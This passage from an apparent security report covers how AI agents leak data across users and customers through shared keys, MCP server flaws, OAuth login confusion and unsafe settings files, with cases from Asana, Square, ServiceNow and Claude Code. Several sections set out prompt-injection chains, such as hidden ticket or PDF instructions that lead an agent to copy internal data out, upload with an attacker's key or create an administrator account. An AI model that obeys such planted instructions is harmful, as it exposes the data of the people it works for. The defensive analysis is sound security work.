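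OpenAI describes the same difficulty in its guide to custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. A GPT can connect to a vector database, and OpenAI warns that the original documents' permissions can be hard to preserve once the database has split the documents into passages. Anyone who can use the GPT can reach every passage. Such leaks are also hard to notice because the leaked information can look like a plausible answer, as when A asks what a bookkeeper normally earns and the agent gives a salary from B's payroll.

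OpenAI's guide also suggests giving a service account read-only access to a company database, to prevent the agent from overwriting or deleting records. This is sensible, but like read-only keys, it doesn't reduce the risk of one customer reading another's records. For personalised services, the guide recommends that each user sign in through OAuth. The service then receives that user's token with the request and can apply that user's permissions.

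Google's Gemini API also assigns files to a project, in this case a Google Cloud project, and a listing covers all the project's files. Each file's metadata includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Someone with a copy of a confidential document could therefore use the listing to check whether another customer has uploaded the same document.

Google differs from Anthropic most in how long it keeps files. Google deletes uploads after 48 hours, whereas Anthropic by default keeps them until someone deletes them. In the accounting example, a faulty listing on Google's service would reveal two days of uploads, while on Anthropic's it could reveal everything the clients had stored since they joined. Google's limit is inconvenient for a client who asks about the same accounts all year, because the application has to upload them again.

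### Who made the request?

Sharing a key among several users makes it harder to find out who caused an action. Auth0's *API Keys and AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that deletes an important database record. The log shows only the company's production key, and Auth0 concludes that the company cannot tell whose request led to the deletion.

Auth0, which sells a service that lets agents use a separate token for each user, goes too far in its conclusion. The application can record the logged-in user's name next to every tool call in its own log, along with the ID that Anthropic returns with each response. But a developer has to set this up before anything goes wrong, and the log covers only requests that pass through the application. If a former contractor or a forgotten script uses the key directly, the company has only the provider's records.

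Those records may omit the relevant event. Anthropic's Activity Feed records when someone uploads, downloads or deletes a file, but not when someone lists files or requests a file's metadata. The accounting firm could not use it to discover that A had seen the names of B's and C's documents. The feed also works only while the organisation has Anthropic's Compliance API switched on, and the organisation can't recover events from before it was switched on.

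### Revoking a shared key

Suppose someone finds the accounting firm's key in a public code repository the day before a tax deadline. The firm can stop a thief by revoking the key, but this also cuts off A, B and C until the firm replaces it everywhere it is used. The firm therefore has a reason to wait until after the deadline, and until it revokes the key, anyone who has it can read all three clients' files. A planned replacement is easier, because the firm can install a second key before it revokes the first. Either way, the new key gives access to the same workspace, so the clients are no better separated than before.

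If each client had a separate workspace and key, the firm could replace C's key without interrupting A or B. If C left, the firm could archive C's workspace. Anthropic then archives every key created for that workspace, and nobody can undo the archiving.

Giving users separate keys does not keep their files apart if the keys share a workspace. For example, when employees sign in to Claude Code with their Claude Console accounts, each gets a personal key, but all the keys belong to one workspace shared by the organisation's Claude Code users. The organisation can cut off one employee without affecting the others, but under Anthropic's general rule, any key with access to the workspace can read whatever anyone uploads there.

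## How servers that connect agents to other services mix up accounts

An accounting firm that gives each client a workspace keeps clients' files separate in the storage its own code manages. Its agent may also need tasks from a project tracker or records from a payment company, and it often gets them through an MCP server run by the company that provides the service. That server handles many customers at once. If it uses the wrong customer's credential or sends a reply to the wrong agent, the firm's workspaces can't prevent the leak.

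### Where the server has to keep customers apart

A local MCP server runs on the user's computer and normally serves one person. A remote server serves everyone who connects to it over the internet, so one fault can expose many customers.

Suppose an employee of a building firm asks an agent which of her tasks are overdue. The agent's application sends a tool call to the tracker's MCP server, with a token that identifies her to that server. The server checks the token, finds the separate credential it holds for her at the tracker, calls the tracker's ordinary API with it, and returns the list. It may be answering the same question for a law firm at the same moment. To keep the two firms apart, it has to get five things right:

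- Login: the person who approves the connection to the tracker must be the person whose agent will use it.
- Stored tokens: the server must choose the tracker credential according to who is calling, and do so on every call.
- Session: anything the server remembers between calls, such as the project she is working on, must stay tied to her.
- Cache: a saved copy of an answer must go only to people who may see the original.
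- Response: the answer must go back to the client that asked.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also lists some less obvious ways data can leak between accounts. One customer's administrators may be able to read logs that contain another customer's data, and an application may reuse a model's context window (the text the model is working from) for a different user without clearing it.

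Mistakes with stored tokens appear to be common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research, *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), as showing that servers often reuse a cached authorisation for later tool calls, regardless of who makes them. In the example, the server would then run the law firm's question with the building firm's credential, which would make the server a confused deputy.

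Many servers require no login. Zhou and colleagues used search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 7,973 live remote MCP servers, and 3,233 of them, about 41%, offered their tools to anyone. Another 29% relied on a fixed token or API key, and the remaining 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 41% overstates the danger. One, however, let any visitor query more than 5,000 records in a company's customer database, containing names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers don't report that anyone else found it.

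### What Asana disclosed, and what others inferred

Asana, which makes software for planning projects and assigning tasks, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their Asana data from other companies' AI applications. On 4 June it discovered a fault that could show one organisation's data to users in another. Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June (Lyons, The Register) and informed customers on 16 June (Mashable, *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users*, 2025). It reset every connection to the server, so customers had to reconnect manually (SANS, *NewsBites*, 2025).

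Asana disclosed that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other users of the MCP server (quoted in UpGuard, 2025). The information was limited to projects, teams, tasks and other objects within an MCP user's permissions. Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) lists comments and uploaded files among the data at risk and attributes to Asana an estimate of about 1,000 affected customers. Affected customers are those whose data a stranger might have read, whether or not anyone did.

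Asana asked customers to review their logs and report any output from their AI tools that belonged to another company. This was reasonable, but it relied on the customers who had received the data to report it, because a company whose tasks had appeared in someone else's chat would have found nothing odd in its own chats.

The cause is unknown outside Asana. According to Lyons, the company's incident report gives no details of the coding error. PointGuard AI's *Asana AI Feature Exposes Cross-Tenant Data via Logic Flaw* attributes the incident to shared logic for processing AI requests, and says that in late May users saw summaries containing other organisations' content. But Asana says it found the fault after that, and its quoted disclosure mentions only possible exposure. A wrong credential, a badly labelled cache entry or a misdirected response could each have caused the fault Asana described.

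Asana's dates show that any exposure of data between customers through its MCP server lasted at most 35 days. They don't establish that the bug was present from launch or that data leaked throughout, so they don't support the conclusion in TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* that the platform had been leaking data for a month. The incident is still the best evidence that a large company's MCP server can fail to separate its customers in ordinary use, without an attacker or prompt injection.

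### Tokens issued for another service

The building firm's employee has one token for the MCP server, and the server holds another for the tracker. A developer may want to use a single token for both so that the server doesn't have to obtain or store a second credential. The server then accepts whatever token the client sends and forwards it to the tracker's API. The Model Context Protocol's official guidance for developers, *Security Best Practices*, calls this token passthrough, and the protocol forbids it.

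Such a server doesn't check that the token was issued for it, so a token issued for a different application may work too. Suppose the employee once let a calendar application use her account. Someone who steals that application's token could present it to the MCP server and act as her. The server also passes the token on unchanged, and the tracker's API may rely on the server to have checked it already.

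Passthrough also makes investigations harder. The MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the tracker's log may show a request as coming from a source other than the server that forwarded it. If a client can use the same token directly with the API, it can bypass limits that the MCP server places on its users, such as a cap on the number of requests.

Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes a company whose MCP server gave clients a token containing the user's name and an access key for the company's internal API. An attacker who obtained the token through a flaw in the login could bypass the MCP server. Obsidian withheld the company's name and reports no actual theft, so the case shows only that harm was possible.

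Under the current rules, a client must name the intended server when it requests a token, and the server must verify that the token was issued for it. As Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges, this binds the token to one service only if the system that issues the token supports such binding.

### Logins that one person starts and another finishes

A server that follows the rule against passthrough often needs two logins. The user's application logs in to the MCP server, and the MCP server logs in to the service behind it. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers they tested in depth.

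An MCP server usually appears to the service as one application, however many agents connect through it. Obsidian tested 660 authorisation servers, the systems that handle OAuth logins and issue tokens, and found that only 27 allowed an unfamiliar client to register itself automatically. MCP servers therefore handle registration themselves and present a single fixed identity to the service.

An attacker can exploit this arrangement if the service remembers that a user has approved the MCP server and doesn't ask again. The attacker registers their own client with the MCP server, gives an address they control for receiving the login code, and sends the user a login link. When the user clicks it, the service recognises the MCP server and skips the approval step. The MCP server then sends a login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and uses the tools as the victim.

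Asking for consent separately for each client isn't enough to protect an MCP server's users. Obsidian found that an attacker could give consent themselves, copy the address the server sent them to next, and pass it to the victim. The server had no way to detect that one person had started the login and another had finished it. To prevent this, it has to store a random value in the browser used to give consent and check for the same value when a browser returns from the service. MCP's guidance now requires both separate consent and this check. It also restricts the cookies that hold these values, because an attacker who controls another address under the same domain might otherwise plant one.

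Square, the payments company, had the consent page but did not prevent one person from finishing a login that another had started. In Obsidian's demonstration, one click by a user who had previously connected to Square's MCP server gave the attacker access to that user's account, including merchant profiles, transaction history and bank account details. Square's initial fix restricted the addresses that new clients could register, but attackers could still use clients registered earlier. Obsidian says that the vendors it contacted in July and August 2025 had fixed their servers by late September, and it reports no victims.

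The same confusion can run in the other direction and connect the attacker's account to the victim's agent. For file uploads this is the more troubling version:

1. The attacker starts linking a storage account to the MCP server and approves the request using their own storage account.
2. The attacker stops before the last step and sends the victim the link that completes it.
3. The victim, who uses the same MCP server, opens the link. If the server doesn't check who started the process, it saves the attacker's storage credential under the victim's name.
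4. The victim later asks the agent to save a report. The server uploads it to the attacker's storage and replies that the upload succeeded.

The result resembles that of the attack on Claude Cowork, but no document has to contain hidden instructions and the agent never handles the attacker's key. The agent presents its own user's valid token to the MCP server, which then uses the wrong storage credential. A proxy that checks the agent's credential can't detect this error because only the server has access to the storage credential.

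There is less evidence for this version. Zhou and colleagues found that 3 of their 119 servers left out the random value or made it predictable, which can let an attacker tie a victim's session to a login the attacker chooses. They didn't demonstrate an upload going to the wrong account. An abstract for a talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon, a developers' conference, warns of "user swapping" in URL-mode elicitation, a feature that sends users to a web page to link an outside account. Model Context Protocol (2025) specifies that the client's own token stays the same during this process, so nothing changes on the agent's side when the wrong account is linked.

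The speakers recommend checking that the token for the MCP server and the token for the outside service belong to the same person. This needs care because they may have registered with a work address at one and a private address at the other. A server could also show the name of the linked account before an upload. An attentive user might then notice that the account is a stranger's, but the security of the upload should not depend on the user noticing.

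Many more servers than these three have weak login systems. All 119 tested servers had at least one flaw, and 114 let an anonymous client register any return address. But the researchers chose their sample from servers that offer automatic registration, and they had to leave out 316 that were behind strict company access controls. The excluded servers may be better protected, so the result doesn't show that every MCP server is vulnerable. An attacker also needs more than an unrestricted return address to take over an account, because the victim still has to open a link and approve the request, unless the service skips the approval step. The researchers used their own accounts and didn't take over anyone else's.

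Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which accompanies the specification of 28 July 2026, deprecates automatic registration in favour of a method in which a client's identity comes from a document at a web address. Servers will probably support the old method for some time, because deprecated features remain for at least twelve months and only three of the 78 MCP authorisation servers that Obsidian checked supported the replacement.

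### Responses that reach the wrong client

A server can identify the user correctly, use the right credential, and still send the response to someone else. This happened in the official MCP software development kit for TypeScript, a library for building servers and clients. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a leak of response data between clients in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 and rates its severity at 7.1 out of 10.

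The kit gives a server two software objects, one that handles the protocol and one, called the transport, that carries messages to and from clients. The leak occurs when a developer uses one pair for several clients. Even in a server that keeps no sessions, the objects have to record which client is waiting for which answer. Developers can easily miss this because such a server seems to have nothing to keep separate. If the building firm and the law firm both give a request the number 1, for example, a shared transport may keep only the more recent entry and send the building firm's tasks to the law firm.

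*CVE-2026-25536* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classes the fault as a race condition, meaning the outcome depends on the timing of operations that run at the same time. An attacker would therefore have limited control over whose data they received. The entry repeats the wording of the original record, so it isn't independent confirmation, but the fix in version 1.26.0 leaves little doubt that the fault existed.

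According to PolicyLayer's *MCP TypeScript SDK*, the new version stops with an error where the old one silently sent a response to the wrong recipient. A developer who reuses the objects therefore has to change the server's code as well as install the update. PolicyLayer also counts six public demonstrations of the fault. They show that the leak can be reproduced, but none of the three accounts identifies a customer who lost data through it. The symptoms resemble those of the Asana incident, but no published evidence connects the two.

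A fault in a shared development kit can spread to every server that uses the kit in the affected way. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares six cases and finds that faults in development kits spread furthest. However, *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies only two issues as data crossing between sessions. Such faults may be rare, or people may rarely notice them.

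The July 2026 specification removed sessions from the protocol. Previously, a server could use a session ID to look up what a client had been doing. Now a server that needs to keep information between calls issues a handle, such as the ID of a shopping cart, and the client returns it with the next tool call. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed this change. In that proposal, the model carries the handle from one call to the next.

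A handle needs the same protection as a file ID, because both are ordinary tool arguments. Under MCP's guidance, servers should store each handle with the user's identity, taken from the verified token, and reject the handle when another user presents it.

The new specification also requires servers to label certain results, including lists of tools and the contents of resources, as public or private. The label controls whether a cache shared by several users may keep a copy. If a server marks the building firm's project plan as public, the cache could give it to the law firm even though the server checked every request correctly. Removing sessions means that a remote server no longer needs a shared session store, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), but developers must still give each client its own objects where the kit requires it.

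### How a write becomes a leak

Data can also reach an outsider through a server that has kept every customer's credentials, sessions and responses apart. The security company Cato demonstrated this in June 2025 with the MCP server of Atlassian, whose software many companies use to handle support requests. Willison (2025) quotes Cato's summary of the attack, which runs as follows:

1. An outsider submits a support ticket that contains hidden instructions.
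2. An employee asks an agent connected to Atlassian's MCP server to work on the ticket.
3. The agent follows the instructions with the employee's permissions, which cover internal data.
4. The agent writes that data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

The outsider uses the same ticket to attack the agent and to receive the data. The company has already given them access to it, so they don't need to supply an API key for the agent or run a server to collect the data. An egress allowlist wouldn't stop this, because the only traffic is to Atlassian, which the agent needs for its work. Separate workspaces or tokens for each company wouldn't help either, because the agent is working for the right employee in the right company's account.

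The harmful step can look like routine work, because support staff add comments to tickets all day. Whether a comment leaks anything depends on who can read it. Figures that might be harmless in a note for colleagues are a disclosure in a reply to the customer. A server with a single tool for adding comments hides this difference from whoever decides whether to allow the call. Its designers could instead provide separate tools for internal notes and replies, and an agent that only summarises tickets would need neither.

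Cato's demonstration shows that this harm is possible, not that an outsider has done it to a real company.

### One secret for every ServiceNow customer

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for IT support, staff requests and similar work. Its Virtual Agent API lets outside chatbots and AI agents connect to a customer's ServiceNow system. Like an MCP server, the API has to establish whom an outside program is acting for.

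In October 2025, the security company AppOmni found that ServiceNow had shipped some of these connections with the same fixed secret for every customer. Anyone who knew the secret could send messages to any customer's system where the connections were active. The secret alone didn't give access to a particular user's data, because ServiceNow still treated the sender as an unknown outsider. The greater fault was that the system linked the sender to a user's account based only on that user's email address, with no password or second check.

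An attacker could therefore pose as an administrator. AppOmni considers that this alone would have been fairly minor, because the attacker could do little more than send support staff a misleading message and would never see the reply. But ServiceNow had also supplied an AI agent that could create records in any table. In AppOmni's demonstration, a researcher posing as an administrator told that agent to create a new user and give it administrator rights. The researcher could then log in normally as that user.

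The researcher who found the flaw confirms the report that many customers shared one integration secret. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability discovered so far, but the company sells security services and has a reason to overstate the severity. Its technical account is more persuasive, and ServiceNow credited AppOmni with the discovery. ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after it was reported, and removed the agent. Customers who ran the software on their own machines had to install the update themselves.

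MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record of the flaw, appeared on 12 January 2026. GCVE, another vulnerability database, holds a copy with an assessment that lists exploitation as "none", meaning that the assessors knew of no attacks. However, an attack that used a valid administrator's identity might have been hard to recognise. A different secret for each customer would have limited someone who stole one to a single organisation, but the thief could still have impersonated anyone there whose email address they knew.

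## Giving each user, session and task its own credential

ServiceNow shipped the same secret to many customers, and the accounting firm used one key for three clients. Each credential gave access to far more than any single request needed. The usual remedy is to issue more credentials, each with less access and a shorter lifetime. This limits the damage from a mistake or theft, but an agent that follows a stranger's instructions can still misuse whatever access it has.

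### Five ways to divide access

Giving each user a separate credential does the most to stop leaks between people who share an application. If the bookkeeper's agent presents a token issued for her, the storage service can apply her permissions and block access to the director's payroll file, even if the application fails to check them. The company can also revoke one person's access without interrupting anyone else's work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

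Giving each user a separate token still leaves that user's data exposed to any hostile document their agent reads. Separate tokens also work only if the application picks the right one for each call and the service keeps its users' files apart, which Anthropic doesn't do within a workspace.

Companies also divide access by environment. They usually test software in one and serve real customers from another, called production, and each should have its own keys. Developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, according to *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US government's standards institute. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets, counted nearly 24 million in public GitHub commits during 2024, according to Kenney and colleagues. The count doesn't show how many of them still worked. If a leaked test key opens only invented invoices, whoever finds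 it can do little with it. But if a developer copies real invoices into the test system to reproduce a fault, the same key exposes customer data.

Claude Cowork gives each session's virtual machine its own token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own credentials. Stopping a session that has gone wrong therefore doesn't log the user out, and a token copied from one session should be useless in the next. Session tokens do little to prevent an attack that finishes within the session.

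Access for a single task can be narrower still. The bookkeeper's agent might get permission to read one invoice for five minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, and removing any extra rights granted for part of a job as soon as that part is done. Its guidance describes a hypothetical support agent that receives broad access when it starts and never has that access checked again. An attacker who takes over the agent's scheduling component can use account functions that should have required a new check for each request.

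It can be difficult to decide what access a task needs before it begins. "File the March invoice" is easy enough, but "find out why our costs rose" could require almost any document the firm has. A credential narrow enough to offer much protection will make the agent fail at some legitimate work. Letting the agent request more access as it works solves this only if something other than the agent decides whether to grant it. Otherwise, instructions hidden in a PDF could lead the agent to give itself more access.

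With separate credentials for reading and writing, an agent that only answers questions can't change or delete records. Kenney and colleagues recommend this separation, and Anthropic's engineers note that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more widely than one that can change live data. A read-only credential doesn't keep data confidential, because the agent may hold another credential that lets it send data out.

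A developer can go further and split the work between two agents, so that the one reading outsiders' documents cannot send anything. The Australian guidance suggests roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". However, the reading agent has to pass its findings to the other agent, and its summary may contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic warns that a system may trust text from one of its own agents more than the original document. It is safer for the reading agent to return values in a fixed form, such as an invoice number and a total, than a paragraph of text.

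### One request from consent to expiry

A token that covers one user, one service and a few minutes has to come from somewhere. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her agent to file the March invoice with a storage service. Her firm's applications get their tokens from an authorisation server, which uses OAuth, the standard that lets a user allow one application to act for them in another. The request can then go through these steps:

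1. **Consent.** The first time she uses the application, it sends her browser to the authorisation server. She logs in there and sees what the application wants to do. If she approves, the server returns a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for a token. Neither the application nor the agent receives her password.
2. **Exchange.** When the agent calls the filing tool, the application presents that token to the authorisation server and asks for a new one. A standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) defines this request. The application can include another token that identifies the agent, and the new token can then name the bookkeeper as the person represented and the agent as the one acting. It can also carry fewer permissions, such as adding files but not reading them.
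3. **Binding.** The application names the storage service as the place where it will use the new token. Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0 (RFC 8707) defines how an OAuth client does this. The authorisation server then issues a token marked for that service alone.
4. **Use.** The storage service checks who issued the token, whether it is meant for this service, whether it is still valid and whether it permits adding files. It stores the invoice and can record both the bookkeeper and the agent in its log.
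5. **Expiry and revocation.** After a few minutes the token stops working. If the bookkeeper leaves, an administrator withdraws the application's access to her account, and the application can obtain no more tokens in her name.

The exchange avoids token passthrough because the storage service never receives the token that the application uses elsewhere. A dishonest employee at the storage service could not use the new token to read the bookkeeper's email, as long as the email service checks which service a token is for.

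Revoking a token may not end access immediately. RFC 8693 does not require a token issued through token exchange to stop working when someone revokes the original. A service that checks a token's signature without contacting the authorisation server will also accept a revoked token until it expires. This is a good reason to keep token lifetimes to minutes, even though the application then has to request tokens more often.

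During those minutes, the token may work for anyone who steals it. To prevent this, NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the application signs a proof for each request with a private cryptographic key. Someone with only the token cannot produce the proof. DPoP does not help when the agent itself makes a harmful request, because the application will sign that request like any other.

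Ordinary OAuth permissions can also be too coarse to limit access to a single invoice. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that lets an application describe the access it wants in more detail. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry a request's details along a chain of services so that each service receives no more authority than the one before it. Both address a problem for agents, which often call a tool that then calls another service.

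Suppose the March invoice contains hidden instructions to copy the firm's customer list into a folder that the supplier can see. The token lets the agent add files but not read any, so the storage service blocks it from opening the list. If the instructions are instead to upload the invoice using an attacker's key, none of these steps helps, because the agent doesn't use the bookkeeper's token for that upload. Preventing the upload requires a control on what leaves the agent's environment, such as the proxy that Anthropic added to Cowork.

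### Keeping the secret away from the agent

Even a short-lived token can leak if the model can see it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) notes that developers often place credentials in the same context window as web pages and emails, which can contain hidden instructions to reveal them. Chauhan and Revankar tried to detect this kind of theft from the model's internal activity before it produced any text. Their detector separated attacks from harmless requests almost perfectly in a controlled test, and it worked better than searching the output for the secret, which an attacker can defeat by having the model encode the secret.

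The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial API usually don't have. The study also doesn't cover credentials that the model puts into the arguments of a tool call, which is how the attacks on Claude sent the attacker's key. Keeping the secret away from the model is simpler and doesn't depend on a detector.

In that design, the agent only names a connection, such as "invoice storage". A proxy outside the agent's environment looks up the key and adds it to the request, but only if the request is going to the host set for that connection. The agent never has the key, so it can't reveal it even if it follows hidden instructions to do so.

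Kenney and colleagues tested such a system, Corvic AI's own product, on 27 September 2026. They ran code in its sandbox with one connection at a time, first to FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic database, and then to GitHub. The code searched for keys in its own settings, in twelve places where programs often store credentials, and in the headers of a request it had prepared. They also had it call services that send back whatever they receive, to see whether the proxy had attached a key for the wrong host.

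All 16 probes gave the expected result. The code found no keys, and the other services received none. The request to GitHub succeeded, which rules out a missing network connection as the reason nothing leaked.

The FRED connection failed because Corvic's system put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the request URL. FRED returned a missing-key error. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored the failure separately from the security probes, but it means the test showed only one connection working.

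The researchers used a small, hand-picked set of cases and don't claim that the result certifies their employer's product. They did not test whether a redirect could carry the key to another host, or whether the system keeps different customers' secrets apart. Their probes also looked only for the product's own keys. An agent with an attacker's key might still be able to use it, unless the proxy rejects keys that it didn't supply.

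The researchers also scored eight threats with and without the system, using their own judgement rather than measurements. They multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because hiding a key doesn't reduce what the key can do, which is true whatever the exact scores.

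### A store of tokens is worth stealing

Moving secrets out of the agent and into a separate store means a thief who gets into that store may take all of them at once. Something similar happened with Drift, Salesloft's chat assistant for company websites. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and each connection had its own OAuth token.

In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Google's threat researchers found that the thefts ran from 8 August until at least 18 August, and that the attackers then searched the copied data for more credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

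The attackers had valid tokens, so they did not need to trick the chat assistant or find a fault in Salesforce. A separate token for each customer can prevent mix-ups between customers, but it couldn't protect them from someone who had stolen many tokens together. Narrower permissions would have limited what the attackers could copy with each token. Shorter token lifetimes help only if the thief can't also steal the longer-lived refresh tokens that an application uses to get new ones.

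Hugging Face, a platform where developers share and run AI models, had a smaller incident in 2024. Kenney and colleagues report that the company detected unauthorised access to secrets users had stored for their hosted applications and advised affected users to replace them. They add that this doesn't prove the intruder took or used every secret.

A central store is still better than keys scattered through chats and configuration files, because the company knows where its secrets are and can replace them quickly. But the store needs tighter protection than any one agent would, and the company should remove connections it no longer uses, since a thief can still use a forgotten token.

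### When the application sends its key to the wrong server

Even a secret the model can't reach is safe only while the application sends it to the right place. Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic, but users can set another address, as companies do to route traffic through their own gateway. A settings file inside a software project can also set the address, and everyone who downloads the project receives that file.

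Donenfeld and Vanunu found that someone could use such a file to steal an API key. When a developer opened a malicious project, Claude Code read the file and began sending requests with the developer's key to the address in the file, before the developer had said whether they trusted the project. The model made no decision in this process, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped.

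The researchers reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later by having Claude Code wait for the user's answer before sending any requests. The CVE Program's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026), the public record of the flaw (CVE-2026-21852), lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected and rates the severity at 5.3 out of 10. An assessment added the same day listed no known attacks.

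That rating lists the loss of confidentiality as low. This seems too mild for a team that shares a workspace, because anyone who steals one key can open the files every colleague has uploaded there.

Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) argues that the fix is incomplete. In July 2026, the security company found that Claude Code would still send the user's sign-in token to an address in a project's settings file in two situations:

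- The user had already trusted the folder, or a folder that contains it. Claude Code didn't ask again when the settings file changed, so a harmful address could arrive in a routine update weeks later.
- Claude Code was running in scripted mode, which developers use for automatic jobs. This mode shows no trust question at all.

Anthropic rated the report "Informative". It expects people to use scripted mode only in projects they trust, and it regards reading settings from the project as intended behaviour. Anthropic has also argued that someone who can change a user's command-line settings already controls the computer. Backslash agrees with this, but a project file is different because an outsider may be able to change it by contributing code, without access to the user's machine.

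Backslash has the better argument about trusted folders, because a person who agreed to open a project in June did not agree to send their credentials to an address that someone added in July. The company proposes that Claude Code prompt the user before sending a credential to any address other than Anthropic's, and that the prompt name the address. This would add little work for a company with one gateway if Claude Code saved the answer. It would not help in scripted mode, where nobody is present to answer and an administrator would have to approve the address in advance.

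The consequences of theft depend on the credential. The ordinary sign-in token has five permissions, including one for uploading files, but it can't create new API keys. Backslash read these permissions from the token but did not try to exploit it, so its account of the possible damage is partly inference. It also tested a narrower token that Anthropic provides for automation, and Anthropic's server denied that token access to the account's API keys. Stealing the narrower token from an automated job would therefore give a thief less access.

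Developers can protect themselves by reviewing changes to the settings file as carefully as changes to code. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's status command shows the address and credential in use. Anthropic also warns users not to put a credential in a project's shared settings file. The case shows why a proxy that holds secrets should not let the agent, or the files it works on, change where the proxy sends those secrets.

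### What official guidance recommends

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, advises developers to handle privileged operations in ordinary code rather than give tokens to the model, and to run tools with the user's own permissions, kept to the minimum. Kenney and colleagues, who summarise this advice, add that the first entry in OWASP's list of ten MCP risks is badly managed tokens and exposed secrets, including long-lived tokens and secrets that remain in a model's memory or in logs.

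The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys. They want companies to keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to all others. For high-impact actions, they recommend issuing credentials only when needed. They also want a central system to recheck permission for every request, since an approval given when the agent started may no longer be right.

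An accounting firm with three clients probably couldn't build all this, though a bank could. The guidance doesn't identify which measures matter most for a small organisation or report tests of how much each one helps. Its general advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would rule out handling clients' payrolls. A firm that goes ahead anyway would do well to start with separate client workspaces and remove permissions its agent doesn't use, which are cheaper than a system of cryptographic identities. The guidance dates from May 2026, and a follow-up by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) on 24 July still refers organisations to it.

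NIST has not yet issued final guidance on agent identity. In February 2026, it published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which outlined a possible project and asked for comments. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk by the head of NIST's digital identity programme. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of those comments and invites feedback on new material as it appears.

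In the meantime, NIST's post advises against sharing credentials with agents, using long-lived keys or granting broad access. It stresses that these are old problems and that OAuth and other existing standards already solve parts of them. The post draws partly on comments NIST received, some from companies with products to sell, including SpruceID, which builds digital identity software and submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026). The Drift thefts are independent support for the advice against long-lived keys, because they show the harm such credentials can cause.

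### Should an agent have its own identity?

There is less agreement on whether an agent should inherit its user's identity and permissions or have an identity of its own. Anthropic's engineers call this an open question and suspect the answer will be a mixture of the two.

Letting an agent inherit its user's permissions is simple. If the bookkeeper can't open the payroll, neither can her agent, and nobody has to maintain a second set of rules. It also prevents a kind of confused deputy problem that the Australian guidance illustrates with an agent for installing software updates. The company gives this agent broad permission to change files. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them. The employee had no permission to delete the logs, so the deletion would have failed if the agent had been limited to the employee's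 permissions.

An agent that inherits a user's access usually gets far more than it needs. The bookkeeper may be allowed to approve payments, but an agent that files invoices has no reason to. The agent's actions also look the same as the bookkeeper's in the logs. NIST objects to this practice mainly because a company needs to be able to show who carried out a transaction, particularly in finance and health care. If a payment goes wrong, the bookkeeper may honestly deny making it even though it is recorded under her name.

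An agent with its own identity can have narrower permissions than its user, and the company can switch it off without suspending the user's account. This is why NIST and the Australian Signals Directorate favour separate identities. But somebody has to create, review and remove these identities, and any that still work after they are needed would pose a similar risk to forgotten keys. An agent may start several helper agents for one task, and if each needs an identity, the company's register could soon contain more agents than employees.

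Token exchange can combine the two positions. One token can name both the user and the agent, and the service can allow only what both of them may do. The service would then refuse to delete logs when the update agent has permission but the employee doesn't, and refuse to approve payments when the bookkeeper has permission but her invoice agent doesn't. NIST's proposal is close to this, since it would tie an agent's identity and permissions to those of the person or system operating it.

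This arrangement needs services that can check two identities at once, and a service that accepts a plain API key can identify only one account. It also needs a user, and an agent that reconciles accounts overnight for a whole department has no user's request to attach to its token. The company therefore has to give the agent standing permissions and name an employee who is responsible for it. When private individuals give an agent the password to their shop or bank account, the shop or bank may be unable to tell that an agent is involved. NIST describes work on credentials for this case as still at an early stage, and expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy to use.

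## Asking for confirmation before an agent writes

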